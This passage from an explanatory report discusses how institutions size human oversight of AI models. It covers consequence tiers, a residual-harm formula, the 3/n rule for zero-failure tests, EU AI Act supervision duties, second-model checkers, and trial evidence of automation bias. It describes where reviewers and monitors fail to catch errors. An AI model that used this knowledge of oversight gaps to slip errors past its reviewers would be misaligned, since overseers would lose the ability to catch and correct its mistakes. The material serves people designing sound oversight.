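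Kaur's calculations show how the consequences of a wrong decision can determine how many trials a test needs. In one example, an evaluator initially considers a system equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and judges releasing an unsafe system to be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If an unsafe system fails once in 100 trials and a safe one half as often, the evaluator needs 915 trials without a failure before release. If the unsafe system fails once in 1,000 trials and the safe one still half as often, the evaluator needs 9,204.

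### Where the two views disagree

The grid below shows how much of the model's work people would review under each view if one factor alone decided it. "Audit" marks the amount of review based only on audit level, and "consequence" marks the amount based only on the consequence tier.

| | Minor consequences (tier 1) | Moderate consequences (tier 2) | Serious or severe consequences (tiers 3 and 4) |
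|---|---|---|---|
| **Not tested in use (levels 1 and 2)** | Audit: approve every output. Consequence: occasional checks. | Audit: approve every output. Consequence: check one in five. | Both: approve every output. |
| **Tested in use (level 3)** | Audit: check one in five. Consequence: occasional checks. | Both: check one in five. | Audit: check one in five. Consequence: approve every output. |
| **Examined inside or traced to training (levels 4 and 5)** | Both: occasional checks. | Audit: occasional checks. Consequence: check one in five. | Audit: occasional checks. Consequence: approve every output. |

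Controls based on audit level differ most from controls based on consequence in two cases, and in both, consequence is the better guide. If an office uses an unaudited model to tidy meeting notes, going by audit level would mean having someone approve every page, which wastes effort on errors that do not matter. If a hospital uses a thoroughly audited model to suggest drug doses, going by audit level would mean having a doctor check only occasionally, which is dangerous even with a low error rate because one mistake can kill.

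Audit level matters most within the right-hand column. Even when a person approves every output, much more harm remains if the model often makes mistakes, and an office that has not tested the model cannot tell how much. Choosing controls by consequence alone ignores this difference, because it would require the same approval whether or not anyone had tested the model. To compare the two cases, the office has to quantify them.

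### The harm formula

The formula for residual risk is

**expected harm = N × p × (1 − d) × h**

Here N is the number of outputs the institution acts on in a year, p is the share of them that contain a serious error, d is the detection rate, and h is the average harm from one serious error that nobody catches. Consequence enters the formula mainly through h. Auditing improves the institution's estimate of p. Supervision raises d, limits on use usually lower N, and declining to deploy the model sets N to zero.

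Suppose 80 letters a year give the wrong appeal date, one claimant in ten misses the deadline as a result, and a missed appeal costs $4,000 on average. Then h is $400 and the expected harm is $32,000 a year. If the 80 letters gave the wrong payment date instead, and each mistake cost the claimant $5 in bank charges, the expected harm would be $400 a year.

The detection rate must count only serious errors. If adjudicators correct every misspelled name but miss half the wrong deadlines, their detection rate is 50%. The formula also uses averages, which suit harms that money can repair. In tier 4, an institution may reasonably set a fixed limit instead of weighing a small chance of killing someone against a large saving of time.

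### What a clean test shows about the error rate

The office usually does not know p and has to infer it from tests. The earlier limits, nearly 6% after fifty clean tests and about 1% after 300, come from a general rule. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n cases all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the limit, set that chance to one in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

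p ≈ 3/n.

An office that checks n outputs and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time.

Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without a single complication, and described it as a good approximation for more than 30 patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* covers its use in drug safety, where regulatory guidance calls for it. The article also warns that the rule can make a side effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is, because 3/n is an upper bound rather than an estimate.

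Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to using the ceiling in a decision formula. They describe Smith's newborn daughter Casey, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negative results. They calculated a 1.8% chance that Casey had the disorder when they used the 3/n ceiling as the test's false-alarm rate, and 5.3% when they used their best estimate, which also drew on experts' knowledge of the test. The ceiling seemed cautious, but it made a dangerous condition look less likely. They recommend using the average of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities.

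For the benefits office, using the ceiling is cautious because more bad letters always mean more harm. The formula then gives an upper limit on the expected harm rather than a forecast. If the office began by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 300 clean tests would bring its average estimate down to about 0.33%, a third of the ceiling. Winkler and colleagues consider that starting point unrealistic and would have the office start with what it knows about similar tools.

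The ceiling on the model's error rate is better for deciding whether the office's controls are strong enough, because claimants would be harmed if the office underestimated the rate. The best estimate is fairer for comparing the model with the staff who now write the letters. If the office compared the model's worst plausible rate with the staff's average rate, it might reject a model that makes fewer mistakes than the staff do.

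### The benefits office's numbers

Suppose the office sends 20,000 letters a year and has run 300 past cases through the model without finding a serious error. The error rate may still be as high as 1%, which would mean 200 letters with serious errors a year. If adjudicators catch 60% of them, 80 still go out. The office has decided it can defend no more than 10, perhaps because staff-written letters have about that many serious errors. It can reach 10 by changing the number of letters the model drafts, the highest error rate the audit leaves possible, or the share of errors adjudicators catch, or by making smaller changes to all three.

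| Approach | Clean tests | Highest plausible error rate | Detection rate | Letters a year | Bad letters that may go out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 300 | 1% | 60% | 20,000 | 80 |
| Test more | 2,400 | 0.125% | 60% | 20,000 | 10 |
| Review better | 300 | 1% | 95% | 20,000 | 10 |
| Use the model less | 300 | 1% | 60% | 2,500 | 10 |
| Some of each | 600 | 0.5% | 80% | 10,000 | 10 |

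Testing more letters is slow. If an adjudicator takes ten minutes to compare a test letter with the case file, 2,400 letters take 400 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work. All 2,400 must also be free of serious errors. A model that averages one serious error in 2,000 letters is well within the office's limit of one in 800, but it has only about a 30% chance of producing 2,400 letters without one. If a single error turns up, the office needs about 3,800 tests in total to support the same limit.

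Reaching 95% detection may be harder still, and the office would have to prove it. It could plant letters with deliberate mistakes among the adjudicators' normal work. By the same 3/n rule, the adjudicators would have to catch all of about 60 planted letters before the office could say with 95% confidence that they miss no more than 5%. The 60% in the starting position also needs evidence, because the 80 depends on it.

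A cap of 2,500 letters is the easiest control to put in place, but staff would have to write the other 17,500. If the office can't manage any of these controls, alone or in combination, it should not use the model for these letters.

Researchers have found ways to measure rare errors with fewer test runs, though none clearly suits a benefits office yet. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three models large numbers of school mathematics problems built from templates. They looked for the kinds of problem on which a model tended to fail, tested those more heavily, and corrected the final estimate for the uneven sampling. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for an equally precise estimate. The method needs problems that a computer can vary and mark automatically, which is not true of claimants' case files.

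*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates rare failure rates from a batch of 1,024 labelled outputs. Ordinary random testing with the same number of labels mostly found no failures. The estimates could be far off when the failures the method provoked differed from those that occur normally. For one set of programming tasks, the method used earlier and later versions of the same model, which customers who rent a model can seldom get. Deeper access to a model can therefore reduce how much testing an institution needs.

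### What the numbers assume

The 3/n rule assumes that the test cases represent the office's real work. Kaur points out that a clean result on one kind of input puts no limit on the error rate for another, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Kim and colleagues found that errors can be very concentrated. In one juggling problem, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, came when a particular fraction was 2/7. A benefits model might similarly do well on everything except claims from people who worked in two states. A random sample of recent files will include such claims about as often as they occur in real work, but 300 typical cases picked by a manager may include none, and all the bad letters may then go to the same group of claimants.

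The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the office writes 12 cases and makes 25 slight variations of each to get its 300. A model that handles one variation correctly will probably handle the others of the same case correctly too. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, under which even a weak correlation of 0.1 within such groups makes the 300 tests only as informative as about 88 independent ones. The ceiling then rises from 1% to about 3.4%, or from 200 bad letters a year to 680. Kaur calls this correction a rough guide, but such correlation certainly raises the ceiling.

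The model must also stay the same, and after an update the safest course is to restart the count. If a supplier changed its model every quarter, the office would have to repeat its 2,400 tests four times a year, which would take 1,600 hours in total, or most of one adjudicator's working year.

The calculation also assumes that adjudicators catch the same share of errors as errors become rarer. This may be optimistic, since someone who has read hundreds of correct letters in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. If more testing establishes an error rate of at most 0.125%, there would be up to 25 bad letters a year. Of those 25, 10 would go out if adjudicators caught 60%, but 17 or 18 would go out if they caught only 30% because they so rarely saw a mistake.

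### Tying measured instability to oversight

A few researchers have tried to turn test results directly into levels of supervision. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested whether 16 models changed their moral judgements when the wording changed. It used 14 dilemmas, two from each of seven fields, including medicine, law and finance. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store", and separately with "He should not rob the store". Two longer versions of these statements mentioned the goal of saving the daughter. Each model answered each version 30 times, for a total of about 27,000 answers.

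Elkins and Chun counted a model as approving of the robbery if it agreed that the man should rob the store or disagreed that he should not. Their instability index is the highest approval rate across the four wordings minus the lowest. A model that always gives the same judgement scores 0, and one that reverses completely scores 1. In the robbery case, approval among the US commercial models rose from 40% when the wording was "should" to 98% when it was "should not". Across all the dilemmas, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were the steadiest at 0.18, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 and two small open-weight models scored 0.86.

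They then sorted the scores into three bands, each with its own amount of oversight.

| Band | Instability index | Proposed oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A | Below 0.20 | The model may work autonomously, with standard logging |
| B | 0.20–0.49 | People review its judgements in high-risk fields |
| C | 0.50 or more | People confirm every judgement |

The limits are lower for finance and law. In finance, band A ends at 0.10 and band C begins at 0.35. In law, the limits are 0.15 and 0.40, and in medicine they stay at 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-5.2 scored 0.37, so it would be in band B for medical questions and band C for financial ones.

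Elkins and Chun warn that nobody has validated these thresholds. They chose 0.20 and 0.50 because the scores of their 16 models clustered around those values. They call the bands illustrative triggers for an institution's internal use, and say that regulators would first need to model the consequences of different errors, consult the people affected and test the thresholds on new data. The index probably overstates the problem, because human coders who read a sample of the answers found that 39 of the 102 counted as approval were not. The study also concerns opinions on dilemmas with no agreed answer. Elkins and Chun did not test whether unstable models are worse at following instructions or applying a rule, so a benefits office could not use the index to predict whether a model will give wrong appeal dates.

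Elkins and Chun set stricter limits for finance than for medicine because the models' answers shifted more on the financial dilemmas, a difference that is based on two dilemmas per field. But the index already measures how much a model's answers shift. A field's limits should instead depend on how much harm a bad judgement does there, and on that basis it is hard to see why medicine should have looser limits than finance.

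Elkins and Chun also advise institutions to assign a band based on the whole range of plausible scores rather than the best estimate. For GPT-5.1, that range is 0.03 to 0.36, which covers bands A and B on the general scale and all three bands on the financial scale. A bank that relied on these results alone would therefore have to treat GPT-5.1, one of the two steadiest models in the study, as if it might belong in the worst band. Testing the model on more dilemmas would narrow the range and might justify lighter oversight.

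## Human supervision: its forms, requirements and workload

How much human supervision raises the detection rate in the harm formula depends on when the person looks, what they can see and how much time they have. A benefits office that promises claimants "human oversight" might have an adjudicator approve every letter before it goes out, or review a case only when a claimant complains.

### Five forms of supervision

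| Form | What the person does | Errors it can stop in time | When it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action (human-in-the-loop) | Accepts, edits or rejects each output before it takes effect | Any error visible from the output and the file | Reviewers have too much to read, or almost never find a mistake |
| Monitoring with power to intervene (human-on-the-loop) | Watches the system act and can stop it | Errors that repeat or build up slowly | Nothing happens for long periods, or actions finish before anyone can react |
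| Review of a sample | Checks some outputs, usually afterwards | Later repeats of an error found in the sample | Nobody acts on the findings |
| Independent second judgement | Decides a case that someone else also decides | One reviewer's slips | The second person relies on the first one's signature |
| Review on appeal | Re-examines a decision when the affected person objects | Few, though it can undo some of the harm | The reviewer sees only the model's summary, or cannot change the result |

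Approval before action gives a person the best chance of stopping an error, provided it comes before the harmful step. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) mentions systems that pick out people for the police to arrest and search. An officer who then reviews the case may release someone the system wrongly picked out, but that person has already been arrested.

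Reviewers can also approve outputs without properly checking them. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, a formal sign-off only, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning. The studies contain repeated warnings that approval becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the text is fluent enough.

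It is hard to tell from approval records whether reviewers are using their own judgment. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have stopped thinking for themselves, or the system may usually have been right. To find out, the auditors would need to know how often officers overruled it when it was wrong.

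Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clearer case. Between 2016 and 2019 it compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but according to the European Union paper many passed them on without proper review, because internal targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

Monitoring works best when errors come in runs. An adjudicator who watches letters go out might notice that every one since ten o'clock gives the old deadline, and stop the rest, but she would probably miss a single wrong date among the day's 80 letters. Long uneventful periods also make it hard to pay attention. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators also faulted Uber for a design that did too little to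 keep her supervising the car. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the problem of automating a job because a machine does it better, then asking a person to check that the machine is doing it properly.

A second person can review a decision sequentially, by confirming or challenging it, or in parallel, with neither reviewer knowing what the other decided. If two adjudicators each catch 60% of bad letters, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. Of the 200 bad letters that the office's tests could not rule out, 32 would go out instead of 80. If they miss the same letters, the second adjudicator adds nothing. Parallel review makes this less likely. The second adjudicator could work out the appeal date from the file before opening the draft, so that neither the draft nor her colleague's decision influences her answer. This takes about twice the reviewing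 time.

Review on appeal works only if the affected person notices the error and objects in time. It is a poor control for wrong appeal deadlines, since a claimant who trusts the date may lose the right to appeal. Claimants also have little reason to contest a letter that awards them too much, although the office may later ask for the money back. Appeals are still useful as evidence of possible errors in other letters. If many come from seasonal workers, the office has reason to re-examine the other letters it sent to that group.

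### What a supervisor needs

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally overrule it, but according to the European Union paper, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. The system also presented its results in a way that made them hard to check. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overruling because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers were therefore short of everything a supervisor needs: competence, information, time, authority to overrule, and freedom from any penalty for doing so.

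A competent supervisor knows both the field and how the system fails. An adjudicator with twenty years' experience of benefit law may not expect a model to invent a paragraph number, because no colleague has ever done so. The paper recommends that supervisors' training include real examples of the system's mistakes, and cites research in which seeing such failures reduced automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

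A supervisor also needs information that the model did not select. In the hospital whose software passed only the five most recent notes to the model, a doctor who reads the same five notes will miss the penicillin allergy and approve the discharge summary. An explanation from the system doesn't solve this. Explanations can help people understand routine outputs, but they often don't show when a case is beyond the system's abilities, and a coherent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

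Work schedules have to include time for human review. Social media moderators often have only seconds to judge a post that an automated system has flagged, and an adjudicator with a hundred letters due by five o'clock is in a similar position.

Authority means being able to change the result. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

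Penalties for overruling a model are often indirect. A supervisor who rejects an output that later proves correct has made a visible mistake, while one who approves a wrong output has acted as most others do. Daily targets for letters also discourage adjudicators from rejecting drafts, as does requiring written reasons only for rejections. The office could also ask for a short note on a few randomly chosen approvals. After a serious error, it should find out whether workload or poor software contributed before blaming the person who signed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system's failure, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

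Even with these measures, people become less alert when errors are rare. To counter this, airport security services insert images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine and immediately tell the screeners whether they caught them. If the benefits office plants letters to measure its detection rate, those letters could also help keep staff alert, as long as the office makes sure that none reaches a claimant.

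### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human supervision between the provider of a high-risk system and the institution that uses it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, some tools that control access to essential public services, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. A model that helps decide who receives unemployment benefit would probably count as high-risk, but one that only words a decision an adjudicator has already made might not.

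The provider's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14* text. The provider must design the system so that people can supervise it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and the setting. It can build these measures into the system or specify them for the institution to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of supervision must be able to:

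- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

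The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires the deploying institution to follow the provider's instructions and assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The institution must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Public bodies have further duties, including an impact assessment.

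Together the two articles cover competence, information and authority. Neither mentions time or protection from penalties, although "support" could reasonably include both. They also set no minimum detection rate. An institution could therefore appoint a trained official with full authority, give her two minutes per case, and plausibly argue that it had complied.

The duty on automation bias is also weak. The provider must enable supervisors to be aware of the bias, but people can know about a bias and still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly, and that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. Context includes caseload and targets, which the institution controls. An institution may also have the provider's duties as well as its own, because the Act treats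 a body as the provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Legislators chose to do this partly because technical standards and national authorities were taking longer than planned to set up. Chaturvedi and colleagues say the high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but that was the original date for the listed uses.

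Systems already in use on the new dates are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The same regulation softened the Act's general duty on staff training, so providers and institutions must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

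### The hours that review takes

Suppose an adjudicator needs six minutes to compare a draft letter with the case file, rather than the ten allowed earlier for a test letter, because she doesn't have to record the comparison. Reviewing all 20,000 letters then takes 2,000 hours a year. If she can read carefully for five hours a day, 220 days a year, she has 1,100 hours, so the office needs nearly two adjudicators who do little else. If it assigns only one, she has 3.3 minutes per letter, and the office can no longer assume that she will catch 60% of the errors.

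Reviewers who catch 60% of the 200 possible bad letters will catch 120, or one for every 17 hours of reading. At the earlier figure of $400 in average harm per wrong appeal date, the review prevents $48,000 of harm a year, or $24 per hour of reading. That may be less than an hour of review costs the office. The office may still owe claimants the review, because losing the right to appeal is more than a financial loss, but it has good reason to look for cheaper ways to catch the same errors.

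Reviewing a sample takes much less time. By the 3/n rule, if 1% of letters are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error, and it takes 30 hours to read. But the sample will contain only about three of the 200 bad letters. The other 197 or so stay uncorrected unless the office uses the errors it found to search for them, for example by reopening every letter that applied the same rule as a faulty one.

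The 95% chance also depends on the adjudicator recognising every error she reads. If she catches 60%, the chance that she finds at least one falls to about 84%, and the office needs a sample of about 500 letters to bring it back to 95%. Even if she misses nothing, a sample of 300 will probably not include rarer errors. If one letter in 1,000 is wrong, the chance that the sample includes one is only 26%.

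A sample of 300 letters spread over a year also means checking only 25 a month. If an unannounced update in June raises the error rate to 1%, June's 25 letters have only a 22% chance of including one with an error. Checking 300 letters every month raises that chance to at least 95% but takes 360 hours a year.

Checking a sample of letters protects people whose letters were not sampled only if the office acts on the findings. The European Union paper therefore recommends samples that represent different groups of people, and higher sampling rates where the risk is greater or the system is less confident.

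### Assigning letters to kinds of review

Few institutions can have someone approve every output, so they have to decide which outputs get which kind of review. The Layered Accountability Architecture Framework (LAAF), published by Chaturvedi and colleagues in August 2026, includes this decision in its human oversight layer. Its other three layers are the model and its origins, the application built on it, and governance and redress. In the oversight layer, a "regime selector" assigns each output to a kind of review. The institution has to justify the assignment, and it tracks how long reviews take and how often reviewers overrule the model.

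LAAF has no rule for making the assignment. Chaturvedi and colleagues list the criteria as an open research question, along with how to match the expected volume of review to the reviewers' capacity. They do advise relying heavily on human review only if someone sees the output before it takes effect. They also say that reviewers must do more of the checking when there is no authoritative reference text against which software can check the output.

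The benefits office could close the gap by using the consequence tiers and audit levels. Suppose it has tested the model on its own cases, and that 4,000 of its 20,000 letters are refusals and 16,000 are awards. Refusals are in tier 3, so an adjudicator approves every one, which takes 400 hours. Awards are in tier 2, so she checks one in five, which takes 320 hours. The total of 720 hours is within the 1,100 that one adjudicator has available.

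The office should repeat this calculation when its caseload changes. If a recession doubled the refusals to 8,000, the total would rise to 1,120 hours, slightly more than she has. The office could then add staff, let the model draft fewer letters, or accept delays. If it does none of these, she will probably spend less time on each letter, and the fall in average review time may be the first sign that she is approving letters without really reviewing them. The rate at which reviewers overrule the model is harder to interpret, because it falls both when the model improves and when reviewers stop checking its drafts.

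Chaturvedi and colleagues do not claim to have evidence that LAAF works, and they found that most research on human oversight was done in simulated conditions. The framework also assumes that a person reviews a single output before anyone acts on it, but an AI agent that can send letters or change records may finish an action before anyone can review it. For agents, they suggest that people authorise actions in advance and that the institution keep the ability to interrupt the agent and undo its actions.

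### Checking by a second model

A second model can read all 20,000 letters without tiring, compare each statement with the current rules, and pass the doubtful letters to an adjudicator. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, a clinical answer contains four claims, three of which the medical guidelines support. Its score of 0.75 is below the hospital's threshold of 0.85, so the answer goes to a person. Another method is to ask the original model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a warning. This method cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time.

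The second model helps less when it makes the same errors as the first. If both learned mainly from text that predates the new benefit rules, the second may approve the repealed deadline for the same reason the first wrote it. Suppose the second model flags 80% of the bad letters whose errors it does not share, and none of the others. It flags 160 of the 200 bad letters if it shares none of their errors, but if it shares half, it flags only 80 and lets 120 through. It will also flag some good letters. A false-alarm rate of 5% would send 990 of them to the adjudicator, adding 99 hours of reading.

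Using a model from a different company may reduce the overlap, but companies often train on much of the same public text. Giving the checker the current regulations is probably more effective, because it then relies less on what it learned in training. For appeal dates, the office may not need a second model. A few lines of code can add 30 days to the date of the decision and compare the result with the date in the letter. The code does not depend on the models' training, but someone still has to change the 30 to 21 when the legislature shortens the deadline.

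## Whether human supervision catches errors

The benefits office's calculations assumed that adjudicators catch 60% of the letters with serious errors. Institutions often make a similar assumption when they say that a person will catch the model's mistakes. That claim has four premises:

1. The person can tell a wrong output from a right one.
2. They look closely enough to notice the error in front of them.
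3. They trust their own judgement when the model disagrees.
4. They act on it.

An error gets through if any of these four premises fails. If each premise holds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones have held, the person stops only about 66% of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Much of the evidence comes from experiments on doctors, including trials in which researchers deliberately put errors into a model's advice.

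### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring how often physicians detect a language model's errors. They built CORA, a dermatology assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

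According to the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 44 of these, the doctor's first answer was also wrong, and the final answer was wrong in all 44. In the other 48, the doctor started with the right answer and kept it 31 times. The doctors therefore finished with the right answer in 31 of 92 cases, or 34%. The share of CORA's errors that they noticed may be somewhat higher, since a doctor could have rejected CORA's answer and still chosen another wrong one.

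In nearly half of cases, then, the doctor had no correct answer to compare with the model's. This is a particular risk when an institution uses a model to help junior staff with difficult work. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

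Some errors are invisible to anyone who sees one case at a time. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who received the alerts patient by patient could not have worked out these rates. An adjudicator would have the same trouble noticing a harsher tone towards one group.

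### Looking closely enough

A reviewer skilled enough to find an error may still miss it because the system has directed their attention elsewhere. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the typical reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

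Language models can also cause harm by leaving things out. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested models on questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. Following the models' recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to notice because nothing in the text of the plan or letter looks wrong. An adjudicator would probably do better with a list of what every refusal letter must contain than with an instruction to read carefully.

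How closely people check also depends on how much effort checking takes. In a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. But in a trial of 50 physicians working on complex written cases, access to GPT-4 made no measurable difference to their diagnostic scores (76% with it and 74% without). Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Neither trial tested this explanation. If it is right, adjudicators should be better at checking an appeal date than whether a claimant had good cause to leave a job.

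### Trusting one's own judgement

Dratsch and colleagues, whose experiment Sánchez also reports, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82% and 46% of the time, so even they were usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap between right and wrong suggestions arises because a correct suggestion also helps.

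Training may not prevent people from accepting a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. That group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

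These averages include the three cases without errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the misled group was right in only about 62% of the flawed cases. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The rest could not be misled by it, so those who did consult it may have done even worse. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show how much the course helped.

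Sources can make wrong advice more persuasive. In 48 decisions, the doctor began with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder. But the same thing could easily happen in the benefits office, where a letter that gives the old appeal deadline could cite the repealed regulation, which would fully support it.

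People show this deference to human experts too. In another experiment covered by Sánchez, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. A hospital that replaced its model's drafts with a senior colleague's would therefore still need someone to check them independently.

### Acting on a doubt

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how people decide when told that a system may be unfair. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. One group decided alone. A second received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and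 a third from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Without AI, their choices somewhat favoured women. The fair system removed this difference, while the generic one led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Yet they followed neither system closely. Even when a system clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which the researchers describe as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. People can disregard much of a system's advice and still discriminate in the direction it suggests.

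The systems were random forests, an older kind of prediction model that gives a grade rather than a written argument, so the result may not apply to a language model that drafts a loan assessment. Still, it casts doubt on whether making supervisors aware of a bias helps much, and such awareness is most of what the EU's AI Act requires on this point.

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants. These professionals saw their role as representing their employer, put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers such guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases. Thirteen volunteers are a weak basis for general claims, but Poland's job centres had a similar problem, with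 managers discouraging advisers from overruling the algorithm.

Human supervision has had better results elsewhere. An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions child-welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's erroneous advice. The trials of doctors cannot establish how well a lawyer checks citations or an adjudicator checks letters, because the material, the time available and the effort of looking something up all differ.

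### People and models together

For an institution deciding whether to add a reviewer, the useful comparison is between the model alone and the model with the reviewer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published from January 2020 to June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most promising where people alone outperformed the AI, and in creating content.

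A combination can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone, so the result does not mean that AI made people worse. It suggests that reviewers add most when they are better at the task than the model. Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models, but later trials in medicine have often had similar results. In the trial of 50 physicians, GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a second trial, on managing patients' care, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it and took longer, but did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

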